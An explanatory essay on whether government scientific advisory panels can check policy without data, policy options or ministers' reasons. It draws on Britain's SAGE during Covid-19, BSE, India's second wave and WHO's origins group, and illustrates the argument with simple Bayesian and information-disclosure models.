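# Can scientific advisers check government policy without access to data, options and reasons?

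## What are scientific advisory bodies, and what would it mean for one to check policy?

A scientific advisory body is a group of experts, mostly from outside government, whom a government appoints to advise it on scientific questions but who have no power to make decisions. Governments use such bodies in areas such as food safety, flooding and epidemics, and the European Union and the United Nations have recently added panels on artificial intelligence. The experts depend on officials for much of what they know about the policy. Officials may share the raw figures or only a summary, and they may or may not tell the experts which measures ministers are considering or, afterwards, what became of the advice. People disagree about whether a panel that depends on officials in this way can still catch a serious mistake. Britain's response to Covid-19 is an unusually well-documented case because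 a public inquiry has since taken evidence from the ministers, officials and scientists involved.

Britain has more than seventy advisory committees and councils, according to the Institute for Government, a London think tank. Their job, under the government's *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils* (2021), is to help departments get hold of scientific information, understand it and judge its relevance. The *Consultation on the code of practice for scientific advisory committees and councils* (2021) describes the usual committee as a chair and several members with expertise or experience in its subject. The sponsoring department or its minister normally appoints them. Members sit as individuals. Under the *Code of practice* for the standing committee on toxicity, for instance, they do not represent an employer, a profession or an interest group, and they have a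 duty to act in the public interest. The same code instructs them to take account of guidance from the health department and the food regulator, so their independence is limited from the start.

An advisory body's work often begins with a commission, a formal request from government for advice on a stated question. Many bodies can also take up questions of their own choosing.

### Standing bodies and emergency bodies

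The environment department, Defra, has a standing, or permanent, Science Advisory Council that considers what evidence the department needs and how it should obtain and use it. Under Defra's *SAC handbook 2021* (2021), the science minister oversees the council's work and meets its chair once or twice a year. This schedule suits questions that are not urgent. For urgent ones, the council can set up a temporary subgroup, and in a national emergency it follows the government's guidance on SAGE, according to the council's *Our governance* page.

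The British government convenes SAGE, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, in a crisis. The group has no permanent existence and, strictly speaking, no members. Patrick Vallance, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser from 2018 to 2023, told the inquiry in *Witness Statement of Sir Patrick Vallance* (2023) that between 2009 and 2020 the group met or held precautionary meetings over emergencies including swine flu, a volcanic ash cloud, the Fukushima nuclear accident, Ebola, the Salisbury poisonings and a reservoir that threatened to burst. Each emergency called for different scientists, which is the argument for having no fixed membership.

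Vallance called SAGE's first precautionary meeting on Covid-19 for 22 January 2020 and chaired it and all the later ones, with Chris Whitty, the Chief Medical Officer for England, as co-chair. In *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, Hallett (2025), the chair of the Covid-19 Inquiry, counted 105 meetings between January 2020 and February 2022, SAGE's longest run, and more than 350 scientists who took part in or contributed to its work. She noted that SAGE had not been designed for a job of that breadth or length.

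Vallance and Whitty, with the secretariat, also drew up the first list of invitations. Vallance conceded to the inquiry that there was a tendency to pick people already known. Leon Danon, a modeller at the University of Bristol, complained that two London institutions dominated the modelling group, which he thought made the advice less robust. Hallett recommended a register of willing experts, refreshed through open calls, to give the next chairs a wider pool. But the chairs, who both hold government posts, would still choose whom to invite.

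Participants at the meetings, who were government or outside experts, argued about the science. Observers came from departments, the Treasury and 10 Downing Street. They could ask a question or clarify a point, and they reported back to their own offices, so the scientists' reasoning reached government by several routes. Participants heard much less from government, because their contact with ministers ran through Vallance and Whitty, who did not relay what ministers had said in private.

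Some of the groups that supplied SAGE with advice were permanent. The health department already had a standing committee of epidemic modellers, SPI-M, whose operational arm for emergencies, SPI-M-O, became a formal sub-group of SAGE. It also had NERVTAG, a committee on new respiratory viruses. The department's protocol was to stand NERVTAG down in an emergency, but officials kept it going outside SAGE, which commissioned work from it. The behavioural scientists' group, SPI-B, had a predecessor in the swine flu outbreak of 2009 but had to start again in February 2020. Hallett found that the two standing committees worked well together, whereas Graham Medley, who co-chaired SPI-M-O, described its early links with SPI-B as non-existent. So although an emergency body is flexible, its members have to learn about one another, and about the government they are advising, while the emergency is under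 way.

### What counts as a check

A check on policy is the ability to detect a serious error and make the decision-maker answer for it while the decision can still be changed. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens (2007), a Dutch scholar of public administration, describes accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as a minister, and a forum, such as a parliament. The actor has an obligation to inform the forum about his conduct and to explain and justify it. The forum can question him and then pass judgement, and he may face consequences, from bad publicity to the loss of office. Bovens argues that the possibility of consequences is essential, because without it the actor is only volunteering information.

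Scientific advisers can supply some of this. They are often best able to question a forecast or an infection figure, and they can give an expert judgement on it. They can sometimes advise without being asked. The Scottish Government's Covid-19 advisory group did so eight times, on subjects from testing to risk communication. In October 2020 two SAGE participants, Angela McLean and John Edmunds, wrote a paper on their own initiative about children's role in spreading the virus, and it prompted further work that SAGE endorsed.

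But advisers cannot require a minister to answer or impose consequences beyond the embarrassment a public statement causes, so they need help from other institutions. A parliament can summon ministers and ultimately remove them. A court can hold a public body to detailed legal standards, which is why Bovens considers legal accountability the least ambiguous kind. The press has no such powers, but Bovens counts it as an increasingly important informal forum because having to explain oneself on television is already a consequence.

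The early secrecy around SAGE is a small example of this division of labour. Details of its preliminary meetings were not made public for more than two months. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, which Parliament appoints to examine the Government Office for Science, pressed for their release. According to Research Professional News' *Parliamentary committee calls for more openness on government bodies*, the MPs said that without their early enquiries the confusion over what advice ministers had received might have lasted until the end of May. In *Government response to Science and Technology Committee report*, the UK Government agreed that openness allows Parliament and the public to hold it to account. That wording fits Bovens's view that transparency is only a prerequisite of accountability, since a published document does not by itself oblige anyone to answer questions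 about it.

Bovens thinks one body need not do all of this. Ombudsmen and audit offices in many countries can scrutinise an agency and expose waste, but they usually cannot enforce a remedy, so parliament has to press the minister. This is the most promising model for a scientific panel. The comparison is imperfect, though, because auditors often work under a statute and to prescribed norms, and a panel that a department can abolish at will may have neither. The campaign group Scientists for Global Responsibility would address this by creating an official watchdog on the government's use of scientific advice. Its proposal, *Do we need an Office for Science Responsibility?*, models the watchdog on the Office for Budget Responsibility, which publishes independent analysis of Britain's public finances.

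A check on policy has to come early enough to change the decision, whereas accountability, as Bovens defines it, looks back at conduct. He classes advice given before a decision with consultation, as an input to policy, because it lacks justification, judgement and consequences. Hallett's public inquiry could question witnesses about the choices of 2020 and judge those choices, but her report came out in November 2025, too late to change them. An early check is possible where the forum has power over the minister. Bovens notes that ministers often adjust a policy because they expect a bad reception, and that a parliamentary committee can make a minister justify his position before he negotiates in Brussels and force him to change it if the case is weak. He gives Denmark's committee on European affairs as an example of an active one.

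### Data, options and reasons

Three kinds of access affect what a panel can detect. Access to data means seeing the measurements and records a policy is based on, in time and in enough detail to analyse them. Access to options means knowing which policies the government is considering and what it is trying to achieve. Access to reasons means being told why the government made a decision, including why it rejected advice.

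In ordinary life, any one of the three can easily occur without the others. Suppose a man is buying a used car and asks a friend who is a mechanic to help.

- **No data.** He tells her which two cars he is considering, what he needs one for, and why he has settled on the older. He does not let her see the service history or look under the bonnet. She can follow his thinking and may find a hole in it, but if the gearbox is worn out she will not know.
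- **No options.** He gives her the full records of the older car and explains that he chose it because it is cheap to run. He never mentions the second car, or that he means to tow a caravan. She reports, correctly, that the car is sound. It cannot pull the caravan.
- **No reasons.** She has inspected both cars and knows about the caravan, and she advises against the older one. He buys it anyway and will not say why. Perhaps he misread the mileage. Perhaps the seller is his brother-in-law and he is content to pay for family peace. She cannot tell a mistake from a preference, so she does not know whether to argue.

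A panel is prone to different errors depending on whether it lacks data, options or reasons. Without data, it tends to miss false premises. If it doesn't know the options, it may give a good answer to a question that nobody is deciding. A panel that isn't given the reasons can suspect that something has gone wrong but has trouble showing it, because the minister may have understood the advice and given more weight to something else.

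### Should advisers check ministers at all?

The Government Office for Science, which supports the chief scientific adviser and runs SAGE's secretariat, argued in its closing submission to the Covid-19 Inquiry in January 2024 that advisers should not be expected to check policy. It said SAGE and the chief adviser were there to advise decision-makers, not to tell them what to do. In its view, elected politicians must balance health against economic, legal and ethical considerations in a pandemic, and science is only one part of that decision. It described SAGE as a temporary group, made up largely of academics, that was not there to make policy or "to check or operationalise the plans being drawn up by the various Government departments". The Office had about 70 staff at the time and no capacity for such work.

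The Office drew a strict conclusion from this about Eat Out to Help Out, a discount on restaurant meals that the government launched in the summer of 2020 without first telling SAGE or the chief adviser. Some witnesses thought the scientists should have objected once they learned of it. The Office replied that objecting after ministers had approved the scheme would have overstepped the boundary between adviser and elected decision-maker.

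This submission came from an interested party, which was also defending its scientists against the charge that Britain had lost the month of February 2020. In the passage, "check" means only going through departments' operational plans for faults. The Office said who should make decisions, but not who should check the people making them. The full objection also needs the claim that checking ministers belongs to elected bodies because nobody elected the scientists. Bovens's account gives that claim some support. In his account, voters delegate power to parliament, which delegates it to ministers. Ministers are politically accountable to parliament, and parliament to voters, but advisory panels are not part of this chain.

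An adviser can expose a factual error without claiming the right to make the decision. When ministers considered cutting the two-metre distancing rule in June 2020, SAGE advised that one metre carried between two and ten times the risk of two metres, with considerable uncertainty. Ministers cut the distance anyway, and the government published a review that acknowledged the higher risk and weighed it against the cost to businesses. Some scientists might have weighed these differently, but there was no factual error for SAGE to expose. If the government had announced that one metre was just as safe, SAGE could have corrected it without limiting ministers' right to choose.

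The Office's submission contains a sharper example. In October 2020 the government prepared a three-tier system of local restrictions for England without asking SAGE about it. Vallance and Whitty heard of the plan shortly before it took effect. On 9 October they wrote to the Cabinet Secretary, the head of the civil service, that two options had a chance of meeting the Prime Minister's goals, either a short national lockdown or a package strong enough to stop infections growing in the worst-hit areas. They said the minimum measures in the top tier would not stop that growth. Vallance added that cases would probably rise under the proposal as it stood, and he acknowledged that the decision was difficult for ministers. Ministers went ahead with the plan, and a second national lockdown followed within weeks.

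Any adviser can warn ministers in the same way, by saying that if they have a certain aim, their plan will not achieve it. This leaves both the aim and the choice of plan to ministers. The warning also fits what senior officials have said they want from scientists inside government. Vallance recalled that Mark Sedwill, a former Cabinet Secretary, described departmental science advisers as "licensed dissidents". But the warning was not a check on policy, because it was sent in a private email and ministers did not have to answer it.

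The reply depends on a fairly clear line between fact and policy, which Sheila Jasanoff questioned in *The Fifth Branch* (1990), a study of scientific advisers to American regulatory agencies. She argued that advisers and officials negotiate the boundary as they go, and that calling something "science" or "policy" is often a way of settling who gets to decide it. One part of the Office's submission supports her argument. The Office classed the choice between voluntary and compulsory measures in March 2020 as policy, not science, but it also described the scientific evidence on whether voluntary measures would work. Models suggested that people had to cut their contacts outside the home by 75 per cent, and surveys that week pointed to a cut of about 40 per cent. Ministers can also blur the line. The Institute for Government's *Science advice in a crisis*, which draws on interviews with officials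 and SAGE participants, concluded that ministers had looked to scientists for judgements that only politicians can make, and that this contributed to the delay of the first lockdown.

Jasanoff's point makes some alleged errors contestable, but not all. A panel could, for example, raise the gap between 75 and 40 with a minister without any theory of the boundary. Roger Pielke Jr. suggested a way to handle the harder cases in *The Honest Broker* (2007). He distinguished the issue advocate, who uses science to argue for one course of action, from the honest broker, who sets out the range of choices and the probable results of each. Hallett recommended something close to the honest broker's role when she wrote that advisers should offer a menu of options and leave the choice to decision-makers. An honest broker has to know which options the government considers open and what it hopes to gain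 from them.

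## How much can advisers infer from a decision alone?

Advisers who see no data, options or reasons can still see what the government does. If ministers usually respond sensibly to threats, a relaxed policy suggests that they found little to worry about. The strength of this evidence depends on how often ministers misjudge threats.

Suppose a government must choose between a strict and a lax policy for a threat, such as a new virus, that has a 30 per cent chance of being serious. It always chooses the lax policy if the threat is harmless, and does so one time in five if the threat is serious. Out of 1,000 such threats, 700 would be harmless and all of those would get the lax policy. The other 300 would be serious, and 60 of those would get the lax policy too. An adviser who sees only that the government chose the lax policy should therefore put the chance that the threat is serious at 60/760,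 or about 8 per cent.

Her estimate has fallen from 30 per cent to 8 only because she trusts the government, since she has learned nothing directly about the threat. If she thought ministers chose the lax policy half the time when a threat was serious, her estimate would be 18 per cent. If she thought they were equally likely to choose it whether or not the threat was serious, her estimate would stay at 30. This reasoning is an awkward basis for checking the government's decision, because she is using the government's usual competence as evidence that it was competent this time.

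Suppose the adviser also has data that are right 90 per cent of the time, and they indicate a serious threat. Such data would correctly flag 54 of the 60 serious threats and wrongly flag 70 of the 700 harmless ones. The chance that the threat is serious rises to 54/124, or about 44 per cent. If she didn't know the decision, the same data would imply a 79 per cent chance, so deferring to ministers makes her discount her own evidence heavily. The calculation also assumes that errors in her data and in the government's judgement are independent. If both rely on the same faulty hospital returns, their agreement should reassure her much less.

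Even if the threat is serious, ministers may have knowingly chosen the lax policy to avoid damage elsewhere. Suppose ministers misread the evidence in 40 of the 60 lax decisions made under a serious threat, and made deliberate trade-offs in the other 20.

| What the adviser has besides the lax decision | Chance that the threat is serious | Chance that ministers misread the evidence | Chance of a deliberate trade-off |
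|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8% | 5% | 3% |
| Data, right 90% of the time, that indicate a serious threat | 44% | 29% | 15% |
| Perfect data that show a serious threat | 100% | 67% | 33% |
| Perfect data and the true reasons | 100% | 100% or 0% | 0% or 100% |

Even perfect data cannot separate mistakes from trade-offs, because the threat is serious in both, so an adviser needs the reasons to tell them apart. An adviser with the 90 per cent data who objected whenever the data conflicted with a lax decision would object in 124 of the 1,000 cases. Of those objections, 36 would catch mistakes, 70 would concern harmless threats, and 18 would concern trade-offs and tell ministers something they already knew.

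### Comparing the options

The adviser also has to know what else the government could have done before she can call a policy worse. Suppose imposing the strict policy does 50 units of harm, and a serious threat does another 20 in spite of it. The lax policy does no harm itself, but a serious threat does 100 units of harm under it. If her best estimate is a 44 per cent chance that the threat is serious, the expected harm is 44 units under the lax policy and about 59 under the strict one, so the lax policy is better on that estimate.

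A third policy might protect only the most vulnerable people, cost 10 and reduce the harm from a serious threat to 40. Its expected total is 27, which makes it clearly better than the lax policy. But this holds only if the government has the staff to carry it out, which an outside adviser may not know. She also needs to know how ministers value the costs. If they put the cost of the strict policy at 30 instead of 50, its total falls to 39, below that of the lax policy, so the lax policy is not the best choice even if the third is unavailable.

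### When silence is evidence

A government that refuses to show its data may reveal something by refusing. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained why with the example of a seller whose boxes each hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box, and he can keep quiet but cannot lie. If he says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have gained by saying "at least three". If he says "at least six", they should conclude that there are exactly six. Buyers assume the worst that fits his statement, so he does best to tell them everything.

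Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal facts about his product but cannot misreport them. He suggested that similar models could describe regulatory decisions and court cases. In the invented example, suppose that officials obtain conclusive figures on the threat soon after every lax decision and want the decision to look right. They publish the figures in the 700 harmless cases and withhold them in the 60 serious ones. An adviser who sees no figures published can then be certain that the threat is serious.

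For this to work, the buyer must be able to verify what the seller shows and know that the seller has the facts. Milgrom pointed out that his model in effect lets the buyer verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". Governments often fail the second condition because they may have no data. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release would not harm the firm's future earnings. One of his answers was that investors may not know whether a manager has any information, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with none. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* applies the idea to a seller whose product tests are sometimes inconclusive, and finds that the seller always withholds something.

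Suppose officials obtain the conclusive figures in only half of the cases. They publish in 350 of the harmless cases and stay silent in the other 350, as well as in all 60 serious ones. When they are silent, the chance of a serious threat is 60/410, or about 15 per cent. If they had the figures nine times out of ten, the chance would be 46 per cent. Silence is therefore weak evidence of a serious threat in the first week of an emergency, when officials have had little time to collect data, and stronger evidence after several months. British officials had real gaps in their own data in 2020, so an adviser would have been wrong to assume that they were concealing every missing number.

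An adviser who cannot see a department's data could still infer much from a list of the data it holds. Independent figures might also help. *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023) models managers facing investors who have their own information, and finds that public information can lead managers to disclose more.

Officials may also overwhelm a panel with selected facts. In a variant of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a few pieces of information, and the salesman presents the most favourable ones. The buyer can infer only that the rest are no more favourable than the least favourable one he has seen. A panel that gets an hour's briefing from officials is in much the same position.

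There are further differences between a government and a seller of apples:

- A government may have a good reason for secrecy. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* deals with information whose release would itself reduce a firm's value, and finds that managers disclose selectively. Intelligence sources and patients' records are public-sector equivalents.
- Buyers know that a seller wants a higher price, so they know which facts he would hide. A government that wants to justify a lockdown would hide reassuring figures, while one that wants to avoid a lockdown would hide alarming ones.
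- A department that has honestly misread its data does not know that it has anything to hide. Suspicion of silence is therefore better at catching concealment than at catching mistakes.
- A suspicious buyer pays less, which is why the seller talks. A suspicious adviser costs the minister nothing unless her suspicion reaches Parliament or the public.

### Reasons that nobody can verify

A minister can always explain a decision, but much of the explanation will concern his beliefs and values, which outsiders cannot easily verify. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied how much such talk can convey when the speaker knows more than the listener and wants something slightly different. They found that the speaker can credibly say only which of several ranges the truth lies in, and that these ranges become more informative as the two sides' interests converge.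 Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected errors in one proof and confirmed the theorem.

Suppose the strength of the case for a lax policy is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The minister knows the number and the panel does not. After hearing him, the panel chooses how strongly to support the policy, aiming to match the strength of the case. The minister always wants 0.1 more support than the case deserves. If the panel believed any exact figure he gave, he would inflate it.

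With these numbers, the minister can credibly tell the panel only whether his case is weaker or stronger than 0.3, in a version of the model from *Lecture 4* of an MIT course (Wolitzky 2024). The panel then gives support equal to the midpoint of the range, either 0.15 or 0.65. A minister whose case is exactly 0.3 wants support of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so he gains nothing by lying. Ministers with weaker cases prefer the lower figure, and those with stronger cases prefer the higher one. If the minister wanted at least 0.25 more support than his case deserved, the panel would learn nothing from what he said.

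The adviser with perfect data is in a worse position. She wants to know whether ministers misread the evidence or made a deliberate trade-off, and a minister will nearly always want her to believe it was a trade-off. Wolitzky notes that a speaker's claims convey no information when the speaker wants the same one of two responses whatever the truth is. The minister claims a trade-off in either case, so the chance that the decision was a mistake remains two-thirds.

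A dated minute of what ministers read and weighed before they decided would help an adviser more than a later explanation, because she can verify it. If she knows the minute exists, a refusal to show it is also evidence, for the reason Grossman gave. Officials who expect her to read the minute may write it defensively, so it is an imperfect guide to the true reasons.

The model is too pessimistic about governments in some respects. In the model, lying carries no penalty and the two sides talk only once, whereas ministers have to explain themselves repeatedly and can lose office for misleading Parliament. A panel can also question two departments separately. Wolitzky describes conditions under which two speakers will both tell the whole truth, because the listener can respond to any contradiction between them with an action that both dislike. Advisers can seldom respond this way because they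 have no power to decide.

Some comparisons are credible even from a speaker who only wants approval. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller doesn't mind which of two products he sells, so he can honestly say which is better. A minister might likewise say truthfully whether schools or hospitals counted for more in his decision, as long as he doesn't mind which answer the panel believes. Wolitzky doubts that such results hold if the speaker even slightly prefers one of the two, and ministers usually have a preference.

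### Decisions made for an audience

What advisers can infer from a decision also depends on whether ministers act on what they know. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) showed that being observed can discourage decision-makers from doing so. In the paper's model, a decision-maker cares only about looking able and does not know how able he is. An observer judges him from the result and, in some versions, also sees the decision.

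Prat's numerical example can be restated in terms of threats. Half of all threats are serious and half of all ministers are able. Able ministers always recognise a serious threat, but can only guess when a threat is harmless. Less able ministers guess every time. Suppose the public sees both the decision and how the threat turned out. If the threat proves serious, the public sees a two-thirds chance that a minister who took it seriously is able, and is certain that one who dismissed it is not. If the threat proves harmless, the chance is one half for both. Dismissing a threat can never improve a minister's reputation, so every minister treats every threat as serious, whatever his own evidence indicates, and is right half the time. If the public saw only whether the policy had succeeded, ministers would follow their evidence and be right five times in eight.

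The pressure depends on how much better able ministers are at recognising serious threats than harmless ones. In the same example, ministers can follow their evidence in full public view if the able ones also recognise a harmless threat at least three times in four. In other settings, the pressure could favour lax policies. If every minister in the first example chose the lax policy to look calm, the adviser could infer nothing from a lax decision, and her estimate would stay at 30 per cent instead of falling to 8.

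Real ministers care about results and votes as well as about looking able, which weakens the effect. Prat's evidence for the effect is also indirect. He cited a comparison in which American pension funds, whose investors discuss strategy with the managers, did worse than mutual funds, whose investors mostly look at returns. That fits his theory, but the two kinds of fund differ in other ways.

Governments could not apply Prat's remedy literally, since nobody can conceal a lockdown, but they can conceal their deliberations. He concluded that they should not reveal an intended action before its consequences are visible. His example was Sweden, where citizens have no right to information about a public decision until the government has implemented it. That is too late for a check on policy. Showing the plans to a panel in confidence may avoid much of the problem Prat described, because a minister's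 career depends far more on voters and colleagues than on the panel's opinion.

Advisers have reputations to protect too. *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* models a committee whose members discuss a question and then vote. If outsiders can see both the discussion and the vote, less able members vote for their original view even when the discussion has persuaded them that it was wrong. If both are secret, members vote according to what the whole group knows.

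## What happens when advisers lack the underlying data?

In early 2020 Britain's epidemic modellers had very few British measurements of Covid-19. They still concluded within weeks that the virus could fill the country's hospitals many times over. But until the middle of March they thought infections were doubling every five to seven days, when the true figure was about three, and SAGE relied on the slower estimate in its advice on when to act.

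### What the British modellers could see

At the end of January the country could carry out 400 to 500 tests a day, and SAGE noted on 4 February that capacity could not rise substantially that winter. Most tests went to people who had travelled to a high-risk country, so someone who caught the virus at work in Leeds would not normally qualify. Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, belonged to SPI-M-O and took part in SAGE. In his evidence to the Covid-19 Inquiry, *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023), he recalled that from late February he was convinced the virus was spreading widely undetected, and was unsure only how widely. When officials began limited testing of intensive care and GP patients, they found community transmission almost at once, and SAGE acknowledged it on 5 March. A week later the government stopped testing in the community to save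 tests for hospitals.

Patient records were slow to reach the modellers too. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *The UK response to covid-19* (2021) found that modelling groups did not have signed data-sharing agreements until mid-February.

| Data | What was lacking | When it improved |
|---|---|---|
| Infections in the general population | Any measurement of them | The Office for National Statistics received its first request for a survey on 17 April and began it in May |
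| Confirmed cases | Public Health England's detailed list, patient by patient | 6 March |
| Hospital patients | Access to NHS England's data for some modelling groups, and a way to tell new admissions from readmissions | Systematic hospital data began to arrive around 13 March, still with serious faults |
| Deaths | Deaths outside hospital, which the health department's daily count left out | 29 April |

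The government had no comprehensive figures on care homes to share. David Spiegelhalter, a Cambridge statistician, told the committee that the early reporting of only hospital deaths had been "really inadequate".

A modeller could learn something even from a poor death count. Whitty told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that Britain had reported 590 cases and 10 deaths by 12 March. Ferguson thought it likely that about 1 per cent of infected people would die. On that assumption, and if death follows infection by about three weeks, 10 deaths imply about 1,000 infections three weeks earlier. By 12 March, that number would have grown to about 18,000 if infections doubled every five days, or 128,000 if they doubled every three. Ten deaths are too few for a precise estimate, but an adviser could tell that the outbreak was far larger than 590 cases. She could not tell how much larger without knowing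 the doubling time.

### How the estimate changed

Vallance told the Commons committee in July 2020 that the modelling groups had at first thought the epidemic was doubling every six or seven days. SAGE's minutes for 16 March give five to six days. With so little British data, the modellers relied partly on data from China. Imperial's Report 9, which Ferguson's team published also on 16 March, based its central estimate that each case infects 2.4 people on the early growth of the outbreak in Wuhan.

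Figures from intensive care units pointed to faster growth. SPI-M-O's *Consensus view on Covid-19* (2020), dated 20 March, put the doubling time of intensive care cases at three to five days and warned that London would very likely run out of intensive care capacity by the end of the month, even if the government added measures that day. SAGE's minutes recorded the faster growth on 23 March, and the Prime Minister announced the lockdown that evening. Two days later, a working group of SPI-M-O (2020) chose a doubling time of 3.3 days as a prudent figure for worst-case planning. The group agreed that, of all the epidemiological factors, doubling time mattered most to how severe a worst case would be if the government had taken some measures.

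Vallance dated the change earlier. He told the committee that SPI-M had seen the doubling time fall to three days in mid-March, and that this was when SAGE advised bringing in the remaining measures as soon as possible. The minutes of 16 March fit poorly with that account, but they do fit a correction in two stages. SAGE corrected its view of the epidemic's size on 13 March, when it recognised that its data were five to seven days old, so the country had more cases than SAGE had thought and might be further along the epidemic curve. Its minutes did not record the faster growth for another ten days.

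The published case count was already a sign of the faster spread. It rose from 40 on 2 March to 590 on 12 March, doubling about every 2.6 days. A modeller had good reason to distrust this, because a count of positive tests rises when officials look harder as well as when the virus spreads. If infections were doubling every five days, they would have grown fourfold in that time, and officials would have had to find nearly four times as large a share of them on 12 March as on 2 March to produce the published count. Such a rise was hard to rule out while contact tracers were following up clusters of returning travellers. Intensive care figures are less affected by this problem, because people who cannot breathe go to hospital whatever the rules on testing.

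### Why two days mattered

An epidemic that doubles every *d* days grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* days. Over 14 days, a doubling time of five days gives roughly 7-fold growth, and a doubling time of three days gives 25-fold. If two modellers agree on the number of infections today but use these different doubling times, their forecasts for a fortnight ahead will differ by a factor of nearly four.

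The difference in doubling time can determine whether there is still time to act. Suppose a city's intensive care units could hold 16 times as many Covid patients as they have now. Patient numbers would reach that limit after four doublings, which take 20 days if they double every five days and 12 if they double every three. SPI-M-O estimated on 20 March that any new measure would need two to three weeks to affect intensive care admissions. A minister who believes he has 20 days might reasonably wait a few more for better evidence, but if he has only 12, it is already too late for a new measure to take effect before the units fill.

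The error also made waiting seem less harmful than it was. A week's delay multiplies infections by about 2.6 if they double every five days, and by about 5 if they double every three.

It had less effect on estimates of how strict the measures needed to be. To stop an epidemic in which each case infects 2.4 others, a government has to prevent about 58 per cent of transmission. If each case infects 2.8 others, a value the SPI-M-O working group considered on 25 March, the figure is 64 per cent. So a panel working from the slower estimate could have recommended roughly the right measures, but much too late.

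### Missing, withheld and late data

Advisers can lack data because nobody has collected them, because the data exist in a form the advisers are not allowed to see, or because they arrive too late to be useful. The British modellers had all three problems at once, and each problem has a different remedy.

Nobody had measured the number of infections in the general population, so a legal order to disclose it would have produced nothing. An early random survey would have found very few infections with the testing capacity of late January. Even if 128,000 people had been infected by 12 March, that was only about one person in 500, so 500 random tests would have found about one infection. Testing every patient with severe pneumonia would have been a better use of the same tests, but the government would have had to set up hospital surveillance before the emergency or scale it up in February.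 Ferguson wrote that several SAGE participants, including Vallance, were frustrated by how long this took.

Hospital records existed, but some modelling groups could not get them, though not necessarily because anyone had decided to withhold them. The Wellcome Sanger Institute, a genetics research centre, told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that several public bodies held health data and that it was unclear which of them held what. Agreements signed in ordinary times would have solved much of this problem.

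Advisers sometimes have to ask before anyone will put a fact on the record. At the SAGE meeting on 13 March, Ferguson asked the NHS England representatives whether the health service could cope with the number of patients expected under any of the plans SAGE had reviewed, even after adding beds. They said it could not. According to Ferguson, NHS staff had indicated this informally before, but never at a SAGE meeting. The modellers had been forecasting demand for weeks without a formal answer on whether the NHS could meet it.

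Late data are the easiest problem to underestimate, because the adviser does have figures. She can correct for a known delay by projecting them forward, but only if she knows the doubling time. If infections double every five days, data that are five to seven days old understate the current total by a factor of 2 to 2.6. If they double every three days, the factor is 3 to 5. A modeller whose estimate of the doubling time was too long would have underestimated the epidemic even after allowing for the delay.

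### BSE, India and the origins of Covid-19

Outside epidemiologists had run into a similar problem with BSE, or mad cow disease, in the 1990s. The agriculture ministry kept a record of every confirmed case in British cattle. Roy Anderson, an academic epidemiologist, asked for access to the records early in the decade, but his group did not get the full set until 1996. In March of that year, ministers acknowledged a probable link between BSE and a fatal human brain disease. The Phillips Inquiry, which reported in 2000 on the government's handling of BSE, examined outside researchers' access to the data.

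Outsiders could see from published totals whether the cattle epidemic was growing or shrinking, but they could not reliably work out how many infected animals people had eaten. A cow typically falls ill about five years after infection, and farmers slaughter most cattle before that age. Epidemiologists estimate the hidden infections from the age and birth year of each sick animal, allowing for the incubation period and the chance that an infected animal lived long enough to show symptoms. Anderson's group, which included the young Ferguson, published this calculation in *Nature* in August 1996. They estimated that about 900,000 cattle had been infected, compared with some 160,000 confirmed cases, and that more than 700,000 infected animals had entered the human food supply. BSE spread slowly, so a week's delay in the data would have done no harm, but the outsiders waited years.

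The ministry's records also allowed a direct test of policy. In 1988 the government had banned the use of feed containing the remains of cattle and sheep. If cattle born after the ban still caught the disease, they were probably still being given banned feed. Ministry scientists noticed such cases, so outsiders with the records would have given a second opinion on an error that officials could already see.

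On 29 April 2021, during India's devastating second wave of Covid-19, scientists publicly appealed to Prime Minister Narendra Modi for the detailed test data that the Indian Council of Medical Research, a government body, had collected since the start of the pandemic. Scroll.in reported that they also wanted genomic data, and SabrangIndia that they wanted clinical data, with safeguards for patients. According to SabrangIndia, they hoped to use the testing data to study how the infection varied from place to place. Careers360's *COVID-19* (2021) quoted the complaint "We begged for data in March 2020, still begging in April 2021."

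The Hindu's *At least 100 scientists petition PM Modi for better access* reported that the scientists without access to data included some whom government bodies had picked to develop new prediction models for the country. Meanwhile, an essay from CASI, the University of Pennsylvania's centre for the study of India, recalled that some people had publicly blamed Indian scientists for failing to warn the government of a second wave. The government's principal scientific adviser responded to the petition by explaining how outside researchers could obtain data, so officials had not refused access entirely.

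The appeal, as Scroll.in summarised it, complained that India had not systematically collected epidemiological data or released them in time. Press reports that week suggested that official figures greatly undercounted cases and deaths. Even full access to the database would not have revealed infections that nobody had tested for. The signatories could still see that the wave was severe and call for measures to slow it, but they had much less basis for predicting where it would spread next.

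The World Health Organization's advisory group on the origins of new pathogens, SAGO, was in a weaker position because it needed data from a government it did not advise. An earlier WHO team had visited Wuhan in January 2021, and The China Story's *Chronology* records that Chinese officials limited its access to important people, data and places. SAGO took over the question later that year. WHO asked China for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, more detail on the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and information about the work and safety conditions at the city's laboratories. China had not supplied this material when SAGO reported in June 2025. SAGO also had not seen the intelligence reports that some other governments held on the subject.

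SAGO concluded that most of the available evidence pointed to a natural spillover from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. It could neither investigate nor rule out a laboratory accident. Some members disagreed with the result, and one resigned and three others asked for their names to be removed from the report.

Some evidence that the Covid-19 virus spread to people from animals came out almost by accident. In early 2023 Chinese scientists uploaded genetic data from swabs taken at a Wuhan market three years before. Researchers abroad downloaded the files before they disappeared from public view, and found traces of raccoon dogs, which can catch the virus, in samples that had also tested positive for it. This showed that a susceptible animal had been in the part of the market where the virus was found, but did not prove that any animal there had been infected.

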